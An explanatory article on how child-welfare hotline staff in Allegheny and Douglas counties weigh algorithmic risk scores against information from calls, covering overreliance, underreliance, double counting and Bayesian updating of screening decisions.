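# Calibrated reliance on AI recommendations in screening decisions: overreliance, underreliance and what the tool cannot see

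## Screening scores and the two ways of misusing them

A screening tool scores or ranks cases, or recommends what to do, to help a person decide which cases need further action. Courts consult such tools on bail, employers on job applications, and child-protection agencies on reports of neglect. The person deciding usually knows something that did not go into the score, such as how a caller learned what she is reporting, but has not had time to read all the records that did. They therefore have to judge how much weight to give the score in each case. People make mistakes both by following a score when they have good reason to depart from it and by setting it aside when they don't.

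Much of the research on this question concerns the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh, introduced the tool at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016 and still uses it. The county Department of Human Services' current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement for it.

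Only a handful of child-welfare agencies had adopted predictive models by August 2026, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Most American agencies still relied on risk checklists that staff complete by hand, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF). ACF's funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), offered $6 million for three-year pilot projects, with hotline intake among the requested uses. The money went to eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation.

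### One report, from the call to the decision

Suppose a neighbour calls to say that two children, aged four and nine, spend most evenings alone and that there is little food in the house. State staff first sort the report by type of allegation. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, which includes physical and sexual abuse, so the score does not affect whether those reports are investigated. Neglect, truancy and drug use by parents fall into a separate legal category, where hotline staff can either screen a report in, sending it on for investigation, or screen it out, closing it without one. The neighbour's report belongs to this discretionary category, which made up about 82% of referrals in the period after the county introduced the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening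 Tool* (2024).

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe the screening process in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped to build the tool. A call screener takes down the allegations, looks up the family in the county's data warehouse, which links records from many public services, and then runs the AFST. The model uses child protection, court and jail records on everyone named in the referral, including parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator, as well as information from the child's birth record. Race is not an input, although the county concedes that some of the inputs correlate with it. For each child in the home, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates.

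The screener never sees that probability. The software converts it into a whole number from 1 to 20, with each number corresponding to a twentieth of the distribution (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). A score of 20 therefore puts a child in the highest-risk twentieth. It does not mean that the chance of removal is 20% or that removal is certain. When a referral covers several children, the screen displays only the highest of their scores, so a household with many children has more chances of producing a high number.

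Removal is also a stand-in for the harm that hotline staff care about. The county's public page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm" within two years, while the technical accounts say it estimates the likelihood of removal, and the two can differ. Anjana Samant, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that removal does not necessarily mean that anyone maltreated the child. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge orders removals after hearing lawyers for all sides. The same document reports a check against hospital records, in which 0.65% of children who scored 20 had a hospital event for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of children who scored 1. That is decent evidence that the score tracks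 some real harms, but it may still miss dangers that seldom end in removal, and some removals may partly reflect how closely the authorities were already watching a family.

For the neighbour's report, the screener sees one of three things. If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the home is under 16, a "high-risk protocol" notice appears in place of the number. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, a "low-risk protocol" notice appears. In all other cases the screener gets the number and no recommendation. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes these rules in a summary of research on such models. The county has changed the thresholds over the years, so older descriptions differ. Rittenhouse and colleagues, for example, describe a low-risk rule that applied only when the score was below 11 and no child was under 12.

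Say the neighbour's report scores 19. The high-risk notice appears and the software sets the decision to "screen in" by default. But the caller has told the screener that a grandmother moved in last week and now spends every evening with the children, which is too recent to appear in any database. The screener can recommend screening the report out, and a supervisor then decides. A decision against the tool's recommendation is called an override. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that an override needs the supervisor's explicit approval when it screens out a high-risk report, but not when it screens in a low-risk one.

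Supervisors use this power. From August 2016 to November 2018, under the first version of the tool, the county investigated 61% of the reports that carried what it then called a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and 31% of those with low scores. In 2024 the department wrote that supervisors still override the defaults "regularly". If the supervisor screens the neighbour's report in, an investigator who never sees the score visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and must finish the investigation within 60 days of the report.

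### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following the tool when the information at hand, properly weighed, favours departing from it. Underreliance means departing from the tool, or ignoring it, when that information favours following it. In the table below, a recommendation counts as right if the information staff had at the time of the call, taken together, supports it.

| | The person follows the tool | The person overrides the tool |
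|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Sound decision | Underreliance. After a high-risk notice: a child stays in danger and nobody visits. After a low-risk notice: a family goes through an investigation it did not need. |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance. After a high-risk notice: a family goes through an investigation it did not need (error of commission). After a low-risk notice: a child stays in danger and nobody visits (error of omission). | Sound decision |

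Overreliance and underreliance can each subject a family to too much attention or too little, depending on what the tool recommended. Staff may send investigators to a blameless family because they followed a wrong recommendation to investigate or because they overrode a correct recommendation not to.

De-Arteaga and colleagues take the terms omission and commission from research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without considering available evidence against it. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a caller describes something frightening, but the screener closes the report because the low-risk notice appears. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a mistaken recommendation and ignoring evidence that contradicts it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject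 an algorithm's advice even when they know it is better than their own judgement. It often begins after they see the algorithm make a mistake.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are habits of mind, but screeners can over-rely or under-rely on a score without either. A screener who thinks a flag is mistaken but lets it stand because screening out requires a supervisor's approval is over-relying without automation bias. Similarly, ignoring a score does not prove aversion. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and seldom changed a decision to match a score. This was underreliance wherever the scores held information that should have changed their decisions, but the study found no principled resistance to algorithms.

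A screener can also trust a score without following it. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the predicted risk is only one factor in a screening decision, along with recent investigations, the agency's resources and the content of the call. A screener may fully believe that a family has a high chance of a court-ordered removal within two years and still screen out today's report because an investigator looked into the same allegation last week.

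The general literature gives at best a weak prediction of whether hotline workers will rely on the score too much or too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most work on automation bias comes from diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit, where a person could in principle find out the truth on the spot. Work on algorithm aversion comes mostly from forecasting, where everyone is sometimes wrong and the algorithm's mistakes are easy to see. Child-welfare screening is forecasting, which suggests aversion. But the high-risk default suggests automation bias, because it turns the score into a decision that stands unless somebody objects.

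### Counting overrides and judging outcomes

Agencies can easily count how often staff override the tool, but a high or low count doesn't show whether they are thinking for themselves or simply following its recommendations.

In a hypothetical set of 100 reports flagged as high-risk, the information at hand favours screening out 40. Staff in one office override exactly those 40 flags and make no errors. Staff in another office also override 40 flags, but choose them at random. On average, 16 of their overrides fall on wrong flags and 24 on right ones. They therefore make 48 errors, dismissing 24 reports that called for a visit and investigating 24 families because of a wrong flag. Both offices override 40% of flags. An office that followed every flag would make 40 errors, fewer than the office that overrode at random.

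Allegheny's 61% figure implies that supervisors overrode about 39% of the early "mandatory" flags, which is compatible with either office. Telling the two apart would require knowing which flags were wrong on the information available during the call. With an independent estimate of how often flags are wrong, the override rate can at least be used to calculate a minimum number of errors. If only five flags in 100 were wrong, an office that overrode 40 of the 100 would have overridden at least 35 correct ones.

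The same caution applies to the figures the county used to argue for the tool. According to the department's 2019 document, before August 2016 hotline staff had screened out one in four of the children whom the model would have placed in the highest-risk group, and had screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases. The county took this as a sign that staff could not use the records properly. But the model sorted the cases into high and low risk, and staff presumably based some of their decisions on what callers had said. It is hard to know how many. Only about 1% of the investigated lowest-risk referrals led to a placement in foster care within two years, so it would be surprising if the calls had justified investigating nearly half of the lowest-risk cases, though an investigation can also help a family without leading to placement.

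The outcome of a case also doesn't show by itself whether the screener used the score well. Suppose a county screens out 1,000 low-risk reports that nothing in the calls could tell apart, and 1% of them conceal a danger serious enough to lead to removal. About ten children are left in that danger. Those ten decisions look terrible afterwards, but the screeners had the same grounds for them as for the other 990, and could have caught all ten only by investigating all 1,000 families. Whether the county should have done that depends on how many needless investigations are justified to avoid missing one child, which is a question about the county's policy, not about how a screener used the score.

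The outcome alone doesn't show whether a screening decision was good. In the county's historical data, about half of the investigated children in the highest-risk group entered foster care within two years. The other half did not, but it would be odd to call every one of those investigations a mistake. A screener who closes a referral without reading its detailed account of violence has decided badly even if the child happens to come to no harm.

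Researchers who work from agency records mostly still have to use outcomes, because nobody wrote down everything the screener knew. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a report as a false negative if the county screened it out and a child from it entered foster care within six months. They count it as a false positive if the county screened it in and no placement followed in that time. They admit that this second measure is hard to interpret, since a family may benefit from an investigation without losing a child, so they add a version that counts an investigation as a false positive if it substantiated none of the allegations. Over tens of thousands of referrals, such rates can show whether decisions got better or worse overall, but not whether any single decision was a case of overreliance.

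The word "calibrated" has two uses in this field. A tool's scores are calibrated when the predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that of 100 reports given a 30% risk, about 30 end in removal. Calibrated reliance describes how a person uses the score, giving it more or less weight in each case depending on what they know beyond the data behind it.

A tool's scores can be calibrated even when its users' reliance on them is not. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 reports a 30% risk of removal. In 50 of them the caller saw the trouble firsthand, and 25 of those end in removal. In the other 50 the caller passed on hearsay, and only five end in removal. The score is calibrated, since 30 of the 100 end in removal, but a screener who treats all 100 alike ignores the difference between a 50% risk and a 10% risk. Conversely, a screener who knows that a tool's stated risks are double the true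 risks can halve them and decide well with a badly calibrated score.

Bayes' rule can combine a stated risk with evidence from a call, but it needs a probability to start from. The AFST gives screeners a rank instead, so a screener who wants to weigh a score of 16 against a caller's story must first guess what risk a 16 represents. A high-risk notice hides even the rank, so screeners can't tell an 18 from a 20.

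## What hotline workers know that the score does not

Hotline staff must weigh a score against a caller's story all day, with no formula for doing it. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied how staff at Allegheny County's hotline do this. Over two visits, they spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They sat beside staff, asked them to think aloud and questioned them between calls. The interviews that followed averaged about 47 minutes.

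The researchers observed few decisions directly. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the AFST, and watched two supervisors make another 14 decisions with the tool in an hour and a half. The cases below therefore include some that the researchers watched and some that staff recalled, and staff may more easily remember the times when they thought the tool was wrong.

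### Facts missing from the records

One screener recalled a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The model counts the months parents have recently spent in the county jail, according to a list of inputs the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published in 2019, so his time in jail may have raised the score. But the model does not account for what kind of relationship a parent has with the child. Staff found no other sign of immediate danger, overrode the tool and screened the report out.

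In another case, the score was low, but staff screened the report in for investigation because the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no data on the visit.

During one observation, a screener saw that a parent had a criminal history but a clean record for the past decade. Other signs suggested that the parent had "started a new life", so the screener set the history aside, which weakened the case for investigating. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about research by the same team, quotes a worker who similarly reasoned that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

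That is a sensible way to read an old record, but it may be a poor reason to distrust a high score. In the county's 2019 list, the jail inputs for parents go back no more than three years. The list includes an input for any earlier stay in the county jail only for alleged perpetrators and the child, and state prison records are not among the data sources. Unless the parent was also the alleged perpetrator, a ten-year-old sentence probably did not raise the score, so a screener who marks the score down because of it is probably adjusting for something that was never counted.

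A few of the screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues observed also doubted some high scores because they thought the scores reflected repeated reports rather than danger to a child. After phone conversations with people connected to the case, the screeners concluded that the parents were reporting each other in a dispute, or that a caller had misread the customs of another culture. They treated either conclusion as a reason to screen out the report. One screener said that parents in custody battles can generate so many reports that the score eventually becomes high enough for an investigation, whatever the latest allegation is.

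The county's documents make it plausible that repeated reports from a custody dispute raise a child's score. The model counts how many times anyone has reported the child in the past 90 days, the past year and the past 18 months. The first version of the AFST also contained a second model, which predicted whether someone would report a child again after the county had screened a report out. The county dropped that model in 2018, partly because high scores could reflect "children embroiled in custody disputes". It is hard to know how far to discount a report from a feuding parent, because that parent may be telling the truth.

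Cultural distance didn't always make staff trust the score less. One screener worried about reports of a dirty house, where it can be hard to tell a danger to the child from the screener's own idea of a decent home. The screener gave the score a little more weight in these cases, as a check on personal bias.

Staff get most of this information from the call itself, and little of it reaches the model. Since late 2018 the AFST has included the type of allegation, but only as broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Caregiver Substance Abuse". A screener hears what happened, how the caller found out and how the caller is related to the family. Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners using these details to build an account of cause and effect in the family. The model applies patterns from thousands of past cases, which can hold on average but mislead when the usual cause is absent, as when the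 parent with the worst record never sees the child.

Some disagreements with the score were about which risk to assess rather than about the facts. One supervisor objected to high scores for 15- and 16-year-olds whose only reported problem was truancy. The score already took truancy into account, since it is one of the allegation types in the model. But the supervisor was asking whether the teenager was in danger, while the model estimates the chance of removal within two years. A teenager may be safe tonight and still have a high chance of ending up in care. Most of the staff said they looked for immediate threats to safety. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that the AFST predicts its intended outcomes better than workers do, but that workers focus on different outcomes.

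### What staff believed about the tool

A screener needs some idea of what went into a score to judge what it leaves out. Most of the Allegheny staff knew very little about this, even after years of using the tool, and one screener asked the interviewer which data it used. Those who remembered any training said it had covered how to run and view the score. The county deliberately told them little about the model because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

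Staff tried to work out for themselves how the score worked. They looked through a family's records, bet informally on the score and discussed results that surprised them. They also experimented by running the score with one relative left out, then again with that relative included. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse to a case that had involved only truancy, and saw the score rise.

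The table compares some of their beliefs with what Kawakami and colleagues and the county's documents report about the model.

| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More past reports mean a higher score. | Past reports do raise the score, though a long history doesn't guarantee a high one. |
| Younger children get higher scores. | This is largely correct. |
| More people on a report mean a higher score. | More parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims raise it, but a larger number of children lowers it. |
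| Receiving welfare benefits raises the score. | The county removed benefit records in November 2018. The new version did use the local poverty rate and, from newly added birth records, whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. |
| The allegation makes little or no difference. | The model has included broad allegation types since 2018. |

The belief about the number of people is less mistaken than it looks. The model gives the number of children a negative weight, but that weight applies when it scores each child separately, with everything else held equal. Staff see only the household's highest score, which an extra child can still raise, and extra children may also have records of their own. A screener who has noticed that big families tend to get high scores could be right about the scores while misunderstanding how the model weights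 the number of children.

If a screener experiments by adding the father to a report and the score jumps, then his records, or the mere presence of another adult, affect the score, but they may still be relevant to the child's safety. One screener described a mother with no child-welfare history whose report became an automatic screen-in once staff added the father, because he had children with other women whose families had a long history with the agency. This looks unfair to the mother, but whether it is also a bad prediction depends on how much time he spends in her home, which staff only sometimes know.

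Staff also could not always make sense of the scores. A supervisor saw one fall from 14 to 7 on a rerun with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this led some workers to regard the tool as unreliable. A screener admitted that staff kept assuming one particular factor must be driving a score. This guess can easily be wrong because the model has more than a hundred weighted inputs.

One worker's beliefs also affected the inputs. When entering allegation types, this worker did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" for fear of raising the score unfairly. This adds the worker's private information to the model, but the score is then no longer an independent check on the worker's judgement. If the worker plays down a report, gets a low score and treats it as reassurance, the same opinion has been counted twice.

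All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said the score helped when they were unsure. One supervisor described how a high score turned "something iffy" into a clear case for investigation, and one screener admitted to following the tool more when in a hurry. Scores of roughly 10 to 14 were little help to anyone. Staff couldn't tell what had produced them and generally disregarded them.

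Several workers said that the score never changed their minds, but one of them changed a recommendation from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score, while the researchers watched. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was below the level for a mandatory screen-in. Pressure from managers may have contributed. If the researchers had only interviewed this screener, they would have recorded that the score had no effect.

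Kawakami and colleagues argue that their findings validate a conjecture by De-Arteaga and colleagues that staff catch mistaken scores by checking them against information the tool lacks. The observations show staff making such checks, but not how often a check caught a bad score and how often it led staff to reject a good one.

### Team meetings in Douglas County

Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, a wealthy and fast-growing suburb of Denver, show more closely what happens when staff see a score. Staff there began using the Douglas County Decision Aide, a tool related to the AFST, in February 2019. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes it in detail. The model draws 460 predictors from child-welfare and public-benefit records. Like the AFST, it scores the chance of removal within two years from 1 to 20. It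 uses the number of people named in a new report and their roles, but not the allegations.

Teams of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers discuss most reports, usually the morning after the reports arrive. The county tried showing teams the score at the start of the discussion and showing it after they had made a decision. Showing it at the start might save time and keep the team from looking only for evidence that fitted its first impression, but some feared that a team that saw a high score first would screen the report in without further thought. The county chose the second option, in which teams reconsider their decision after seeing the score.

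This order is useful to researchers because a team has to give its reasons before it knows the score it may have to argue against. Martin Eiermann, Wildeman and two co-authors studied transcripts of these meetings from soon after the tool's introduction. The county videotaped 52 meetings and got usable recordings of 41, which covered 207 reports. The recordings were part of a randomised trial, so only some of the teams could see scores. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, with a range of one to 40 minutes. They knew they were on camera, which may have slightly improved their behaviour.

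When a score matched the team's decision, the discussion ended quickly. If the team had decided to screen out a report and the score was low, someone would say that it "makes sense", and the team would move on to the next report. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." The researchers found no case of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's decision.

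Scores in the middle irritated people, as they did in Allegheny. One team, still undecided after a long discussion of a complex report, looked up the score and found an 8. The response was, "It's like, eh?" Another caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me," and a third called such scores "useless".

For the 8, at least, it was a mistake to treat the score as neutral. Unlike the AFST's screen, the Douglas County screen shows the chance of removal for each score. Scores below 9 meant a chance of less than 5%, compared with 35% for a score of 20. An 8 is near the middle of the scale but near the bottom of the range of risk, so it gave the undecided team a modest reason to screen the report out. In the transcripts, caseworkers discussed the scores but never the percentages beside them. The team may still have had good grounds for staying undecided.

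Caseworkers often expected a particular score before they looked it up, and sometimes made a game of guessing it. They assumed a long family history would raise the score. In one game, a caseworker guessed 8, heard that the family's history was "not too bad" and decided to "stick with 8". They talked most about scores that did not match what they expected.

Wildeman and his colleagues sort the teams' explanations for such clashes into three kinds. Some caseworkers said the score relied too heavily on the past. Others thought it gave too much weight to particular risk factors, especially alcohol. A third group pointed to circumstances the tool could not take into account, such as a complicated custody arrangement or an informant going through a divorce. Teams readily believed health workers and police officers but repeatedly questioned what young children and divorcing adults had told the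 agency.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, one member returned to the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. The score added no facts about the injury, but it made the team take its doubts more seriously. In the other, the team had screened out a report of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open referral on the child. After the team saw a score of 20, a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable", and the team asked the colleagues handling the open referral to look into the new concerns too. Both changes led to more scrutiny of a family, consistent with the slight rise in high-risk screen-ins in the wider trial.

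The true rate of changes was higher than the roughly 1% implied by two changes in 207 reports, because many of those reports went to teams that had no score. The researchers also regressed screening decisions on scores and found no significant association (coefficient −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04). They take this to confirm that the scores rarely led anyone to reconsider.

This is weak confirmation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point. The odds of an investigation could therefore be three times as high at a score of 20 (the highest) as at a score of 1 (the lowest), or less than a sixth as high. The reasoning is also doubtful, because if caseworkers' own judgement tracked the same risks as the tool, they would investigate more of the high-scoring families even without seeing the scores. So if there was no association, the caseworkers were probably judging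 something quite different from what the tool measures, such as whether the new allegation was serious enough to justify a visit.

Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) describe similar habits in two unnamed county agencies in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*. They conducted 26 interviews and watched staff use the tools seven times, then discussed their first findings with 39 people in focus groups. Teams compared the prediction with the report and the family's history, and sometimes decided against the prediction. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as an extra source of information, but staff complained that its output often didn't fit what the report was about. Staff also described using the tool in group decisions and during a research study, as in Douglas County, so Douglas may be one of the two counties and the paper may not be independent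 confirmation.

### Explaining a score away

A caseworker who explains away a high score may have important information that the tool lacks, or may be defending a decision the team has already made. A transcript cannot show which, but it does record the reasons people gave, and researchers can check some of those reasons against the data the tool used.

A few of the workers' reasons for discounting a score hold up well. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. The new report showed that the child was living part of the time with a step-parent. The tool did not use such details from new reports, so the team had information that the score did not reflect. This was a good reason to give the score less weight, but it did not by itself show that the child was safe, since nobody had shown that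 the step-parent was any safer.

Other reasons were already part of the score. A team screened out a report with a score of 19, reasoning that the earlier concerns "are from the past" and that the agency had investigated them. But the predictors that Vaithianathan and colleagues list already include how long ago earlier reports came in and whether the county had screened them in, so marking the score down for these reasons counts them twice.

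Some explanations of the score were wrong about how the tool worked. Caseworkers could see parents' court records and expected a criminal history to raise the score, but the Douglas model didn't use criminal records. One caseworker attributed a low score to the only history being a single drink-driving charge, which the model could not have counted. In another case, a report alleged heavy drinking but added that the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team decided that the score was inflated "probably because of the alcohol". The model didn't use current allegations either, so this one cannot have raised the score, though earlier child-welfare records might have.

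A team can misunderstand how the tool produced a score and still make the right decision about a family. In the drink-driving case, the team was worried about a recent divorce that seemed to have set off drinking and drug use. The tool had no information about this, so the team was right to think that a low score offered little reassurance.

The clearest sign of rationalisation is that caseworkers objected to scores only when they disagreed with them. If a score is unreliable because it leaves out the current allegation, it is just as unreliable when it supports the team's decision. A family with no records will tend to get a low score whether or not its children are safe, yet teams took low scores as support for screening out. A team that weighed the tool's limits evenly would sometimes say that a reassuring score meant very little. There may be a more innocent explanation: a score that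 agrees with the team doesn't change the decision, and the next report is waiting. Even so, teams that question only unwelcome scores will learn much more about the tool's mistakes than about their own.

Older records from Douglas County give a rough idea of how much staff knew. Vaithianathan and colleagues computed scores for reports from January 2016 to April 2017, before the tool existed. Staff had screened out more than 40% of the children who would have scored 20. Of those children, 27% were back in the system and in placement within two years. That is not far below the 35% that the tool gives for a score of 20, as it should have been if staff had screened these children out based on reliable signs of safety.

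The two percentages are not strictly comparable. The 35% is a prediction of what happens after an investigation, based on records from across the Denver area. A child whose report the county has screened out needs a fresh report before any removal, which ought to make the 27% lower even if staff had chosen these children at random. The comparison suggests that what staff learned from calls only weakly separated safe children from endangered ones, at least among those with the highest scores. It does not show how good any particular reason for screening out a child was, and a few very good reasons, such as a dangerous parent's complete absence, could be hidden among many poor ones.

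Agencies could test which of their workers' reasons are reliable. Douglas teams already decide before they see the score, so they could also record their main reason then, in a form the county can count later. After a few years, the county could look at children with the same score and compare those whose dangerous parent no longer had contact with them to the rest. If far fewer of the first group came to harm, staff would be right to override high scores for that reason and would have some idea how much weight to give it.

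## How to combine a score with information it lacks

If Douglas County compared children with the same score in this way, it would learn how strongly each of its workers' reasons bears on a child's safety. The usual measure of that strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a piece of evidence appears when the feared outcome will happen than when it won't. Probability theory gives a rule for calculating an exact corrected risk from the original risk and the likelihood ratio. Nobody does this arithmetic during a call, and screeners would have to guess most of the ratios. But the rule defines what it means to weigh information properly, and numbers make some common mistakes easier to see.

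### The odds rule

Odds are the number of cases that end badly divided by the number that don't. A 20% risk means one bad case for every four others, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, in this case 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%.

Suppose a calibrated tool gives each of 1,000 reports a 20% risk of serious harm. About 200 will end in harm and 800 will not. Some callers mention that a capable relative has just moved in, which the tool cannot take into account. If callers mention this in 10% of the reports that end in harm and 30% of the others, they mention it in 20 reports that end in harm and 240 that don't. When a screener hears about such a relative, the risk of serious harm is therefore 20 in 260, or about 8%.

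The odds began at 200 to 800. The news about the relative kept a tenth of the 200 and three-tenths of the 800, which multiplied the odds by one-third. The general rule is:

new odds = odds implied by the score × likelihood ratio of the new evidence

Write H for harm, s for the score and e for the evidence. Among reports with score s, the share with both harm and the evidence is P(H | s) × P(e | H, s), and the share with the evidence but no harm is P(not H | s) × P(e | not H, s). Dividing one by the other gives the new odds:

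P(H | s, e) / P(not H | s, e) = P(H | s) / P(not H | s) × P(e | H, s) / P(e | not H, s)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, here 10% ÷ 30%, or 1/3.

Evidence can also raise a low score. Of 1,000 reports with a 4% risk, 40 end in harm and 960 do not. A detail that appears in 30% of the harmful cases and 5% of the others, a ratio of 6, appears in 12 harmful cases and 48 harmless ones. If a caller describes that detail, the risk rises to 12 in 60, or 20%.

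Whether to investigate a family at 8% or 20% risk depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule of acting when the odds exceed the harm of a needless action divided by the harm of a missed case. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the odds must exceed 1 to 9, which is a risk of 10%. At that risk, investigating ten families would mean nine needless investigations on average, and investigating none would mean one missed case, which is equally bad.

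With that threshold, the new evidence reverses both decisions. The report that scored 20% no longer warrants an investigation, because what the screener heard about the relative lowers the estimate to 8%. The report that scored 4% looked safe to close, but it needs a visit now that the estimate is 20%. The figure of nine is only an illustration, and an agency that chose four instead would have a threshold of 20%.

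The rule also requires stronger evidence for an override the further the score lies from the threshold.

| Risk implied by the score | Odds | Likelihood ratio that changes the decision, with a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | above 11 |
| 4% | 1 to 24 | above 2.7 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | below 0.44 |
| 35% | 7 to 13 | below 0.21 |

The last row uses the removal risk that Douglas County's tool displays for its highest score. If removal were the outcome that mattered, a team would need evidence to close such a report that is nearly five times as common among families not heading for a removal as among those that are. A screener who gives the score the same weight in every case will get many of these decisions wrong, because a fact strong enough to overturn a 20% score may be far too weak to overturn a 35% one.

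The case of the relative who moved in is fairly close. If the true ratio had been 1/2 instead of 1/3, the risk would have fallen only to 11%, and the screener should have sent someone. People's guesses about such ratios are rough, so a screener has good reason to move a guess closer to 1, and to be wary of an override that depends on getting the ratio exactly right.

### Counting the same evidence twice

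The likelihood ratio in the rule compares reports with the same score. Leaving out that condition causes a serious error, because the screener can count the same evidence twice. Suppose that among all reported families, a long history of earlier reports is three times as common where harm is coming as where it is not. The tool has already counted those earlier reports in its 20% estimate. If a screener then sees the long history in the file and multiplies the odds by 3, they rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a risk of 43%.

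The right answer is still 20%, provided the model has weighted the history well. A family with a long history and a 20% score must have a less worrying record in other respects, or it would have scored higher. Among reports that score 20%, a long history therefore doesn't help separate the dangerous cases from the safe ones, and its likelihood ratio is 1.

Often the new information only partly overlaps with what the tool already has. Suppose a caller says that a father drinks heavily, and the tool already has his drink-driving convictions. The call may still add something, such as that he was drunk last night while alone with a baby, but it adds less than it would about a man with a clean record. If the model gives an input too much weight, the ratio for that input among cases with equal scores falls below 1, and a screener would be right to adjust the score down. The Douglas County caseworkers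 who objected that a score relied too heavily on the past were, in effect, saying that the model made this error. They could be right, but a team can't establish that just by pointing out that the concerns are old.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much independent evidence can add. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag from either multiplies the odds of disease by 70. One flag raises the risk from 0.1% to only 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83% if the doctor and the system relied on separate evidence. If the system had read the doctor's evidence in the same way the doctor did, its flag would add nothing and the risk would stay at 6.5%. A doctor who mistook that flag for independent evidence would overestimate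 the risk by more than 76 percentage points.

An accurate score can make a screener's estimate worse if the screener counts the same information twice. Suppose a screener knows ten equally informative facts about a family, and the score is based on four of them. The score adds no information, but a screener who treats it as new evidence counts those four facts twice, which raises the average squared error of the estimate by about 12%. In Amin and colleagues' model, people who ignore overlap still benefit from an AI system that relies mostly on facts they don't have. With more overlap, a weak system makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. With even more overlap, the assisted person is never the best choice, and the decision should go either to the person alone or to the system alone.

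Professionals appear to make this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve accuracy on average. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. According to the paper's theory, people who only give a prediction too little weight still benefit from seeing it, but people who wrongly treat it as independent can do worse than if they had not seen it.

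A screener who wants to avoid double counting needs to know what information the tool has used, and most of the Allegheny staff did not know this. An agency can use its records to check whether staff add information to a score, by testing whether their judgements still predict outcomes among cases with the same score. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test for 2,893 emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. At most levels of the standard risk score for this condition, including those just above and below the recommended cut-off for admission, the patients whom doctors hospitalised were more likely to have an adverse event than those they sent home. The doctors evidently had information that the score did not reflect.

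It is much harder to find out which of their reasons were good. Alur and colleagues sorted the patients into 669 groups that matched on all nine of the score's inputs, and most groups contained only a handful of people. They could show that the doctors' judgement helped on average, but not which patients it helped with. A child-welfare model with hundreds of inputs would split its cases into far smaller groups, so an agency would do better to compare reports with similar scores than to look for families that match on every input.

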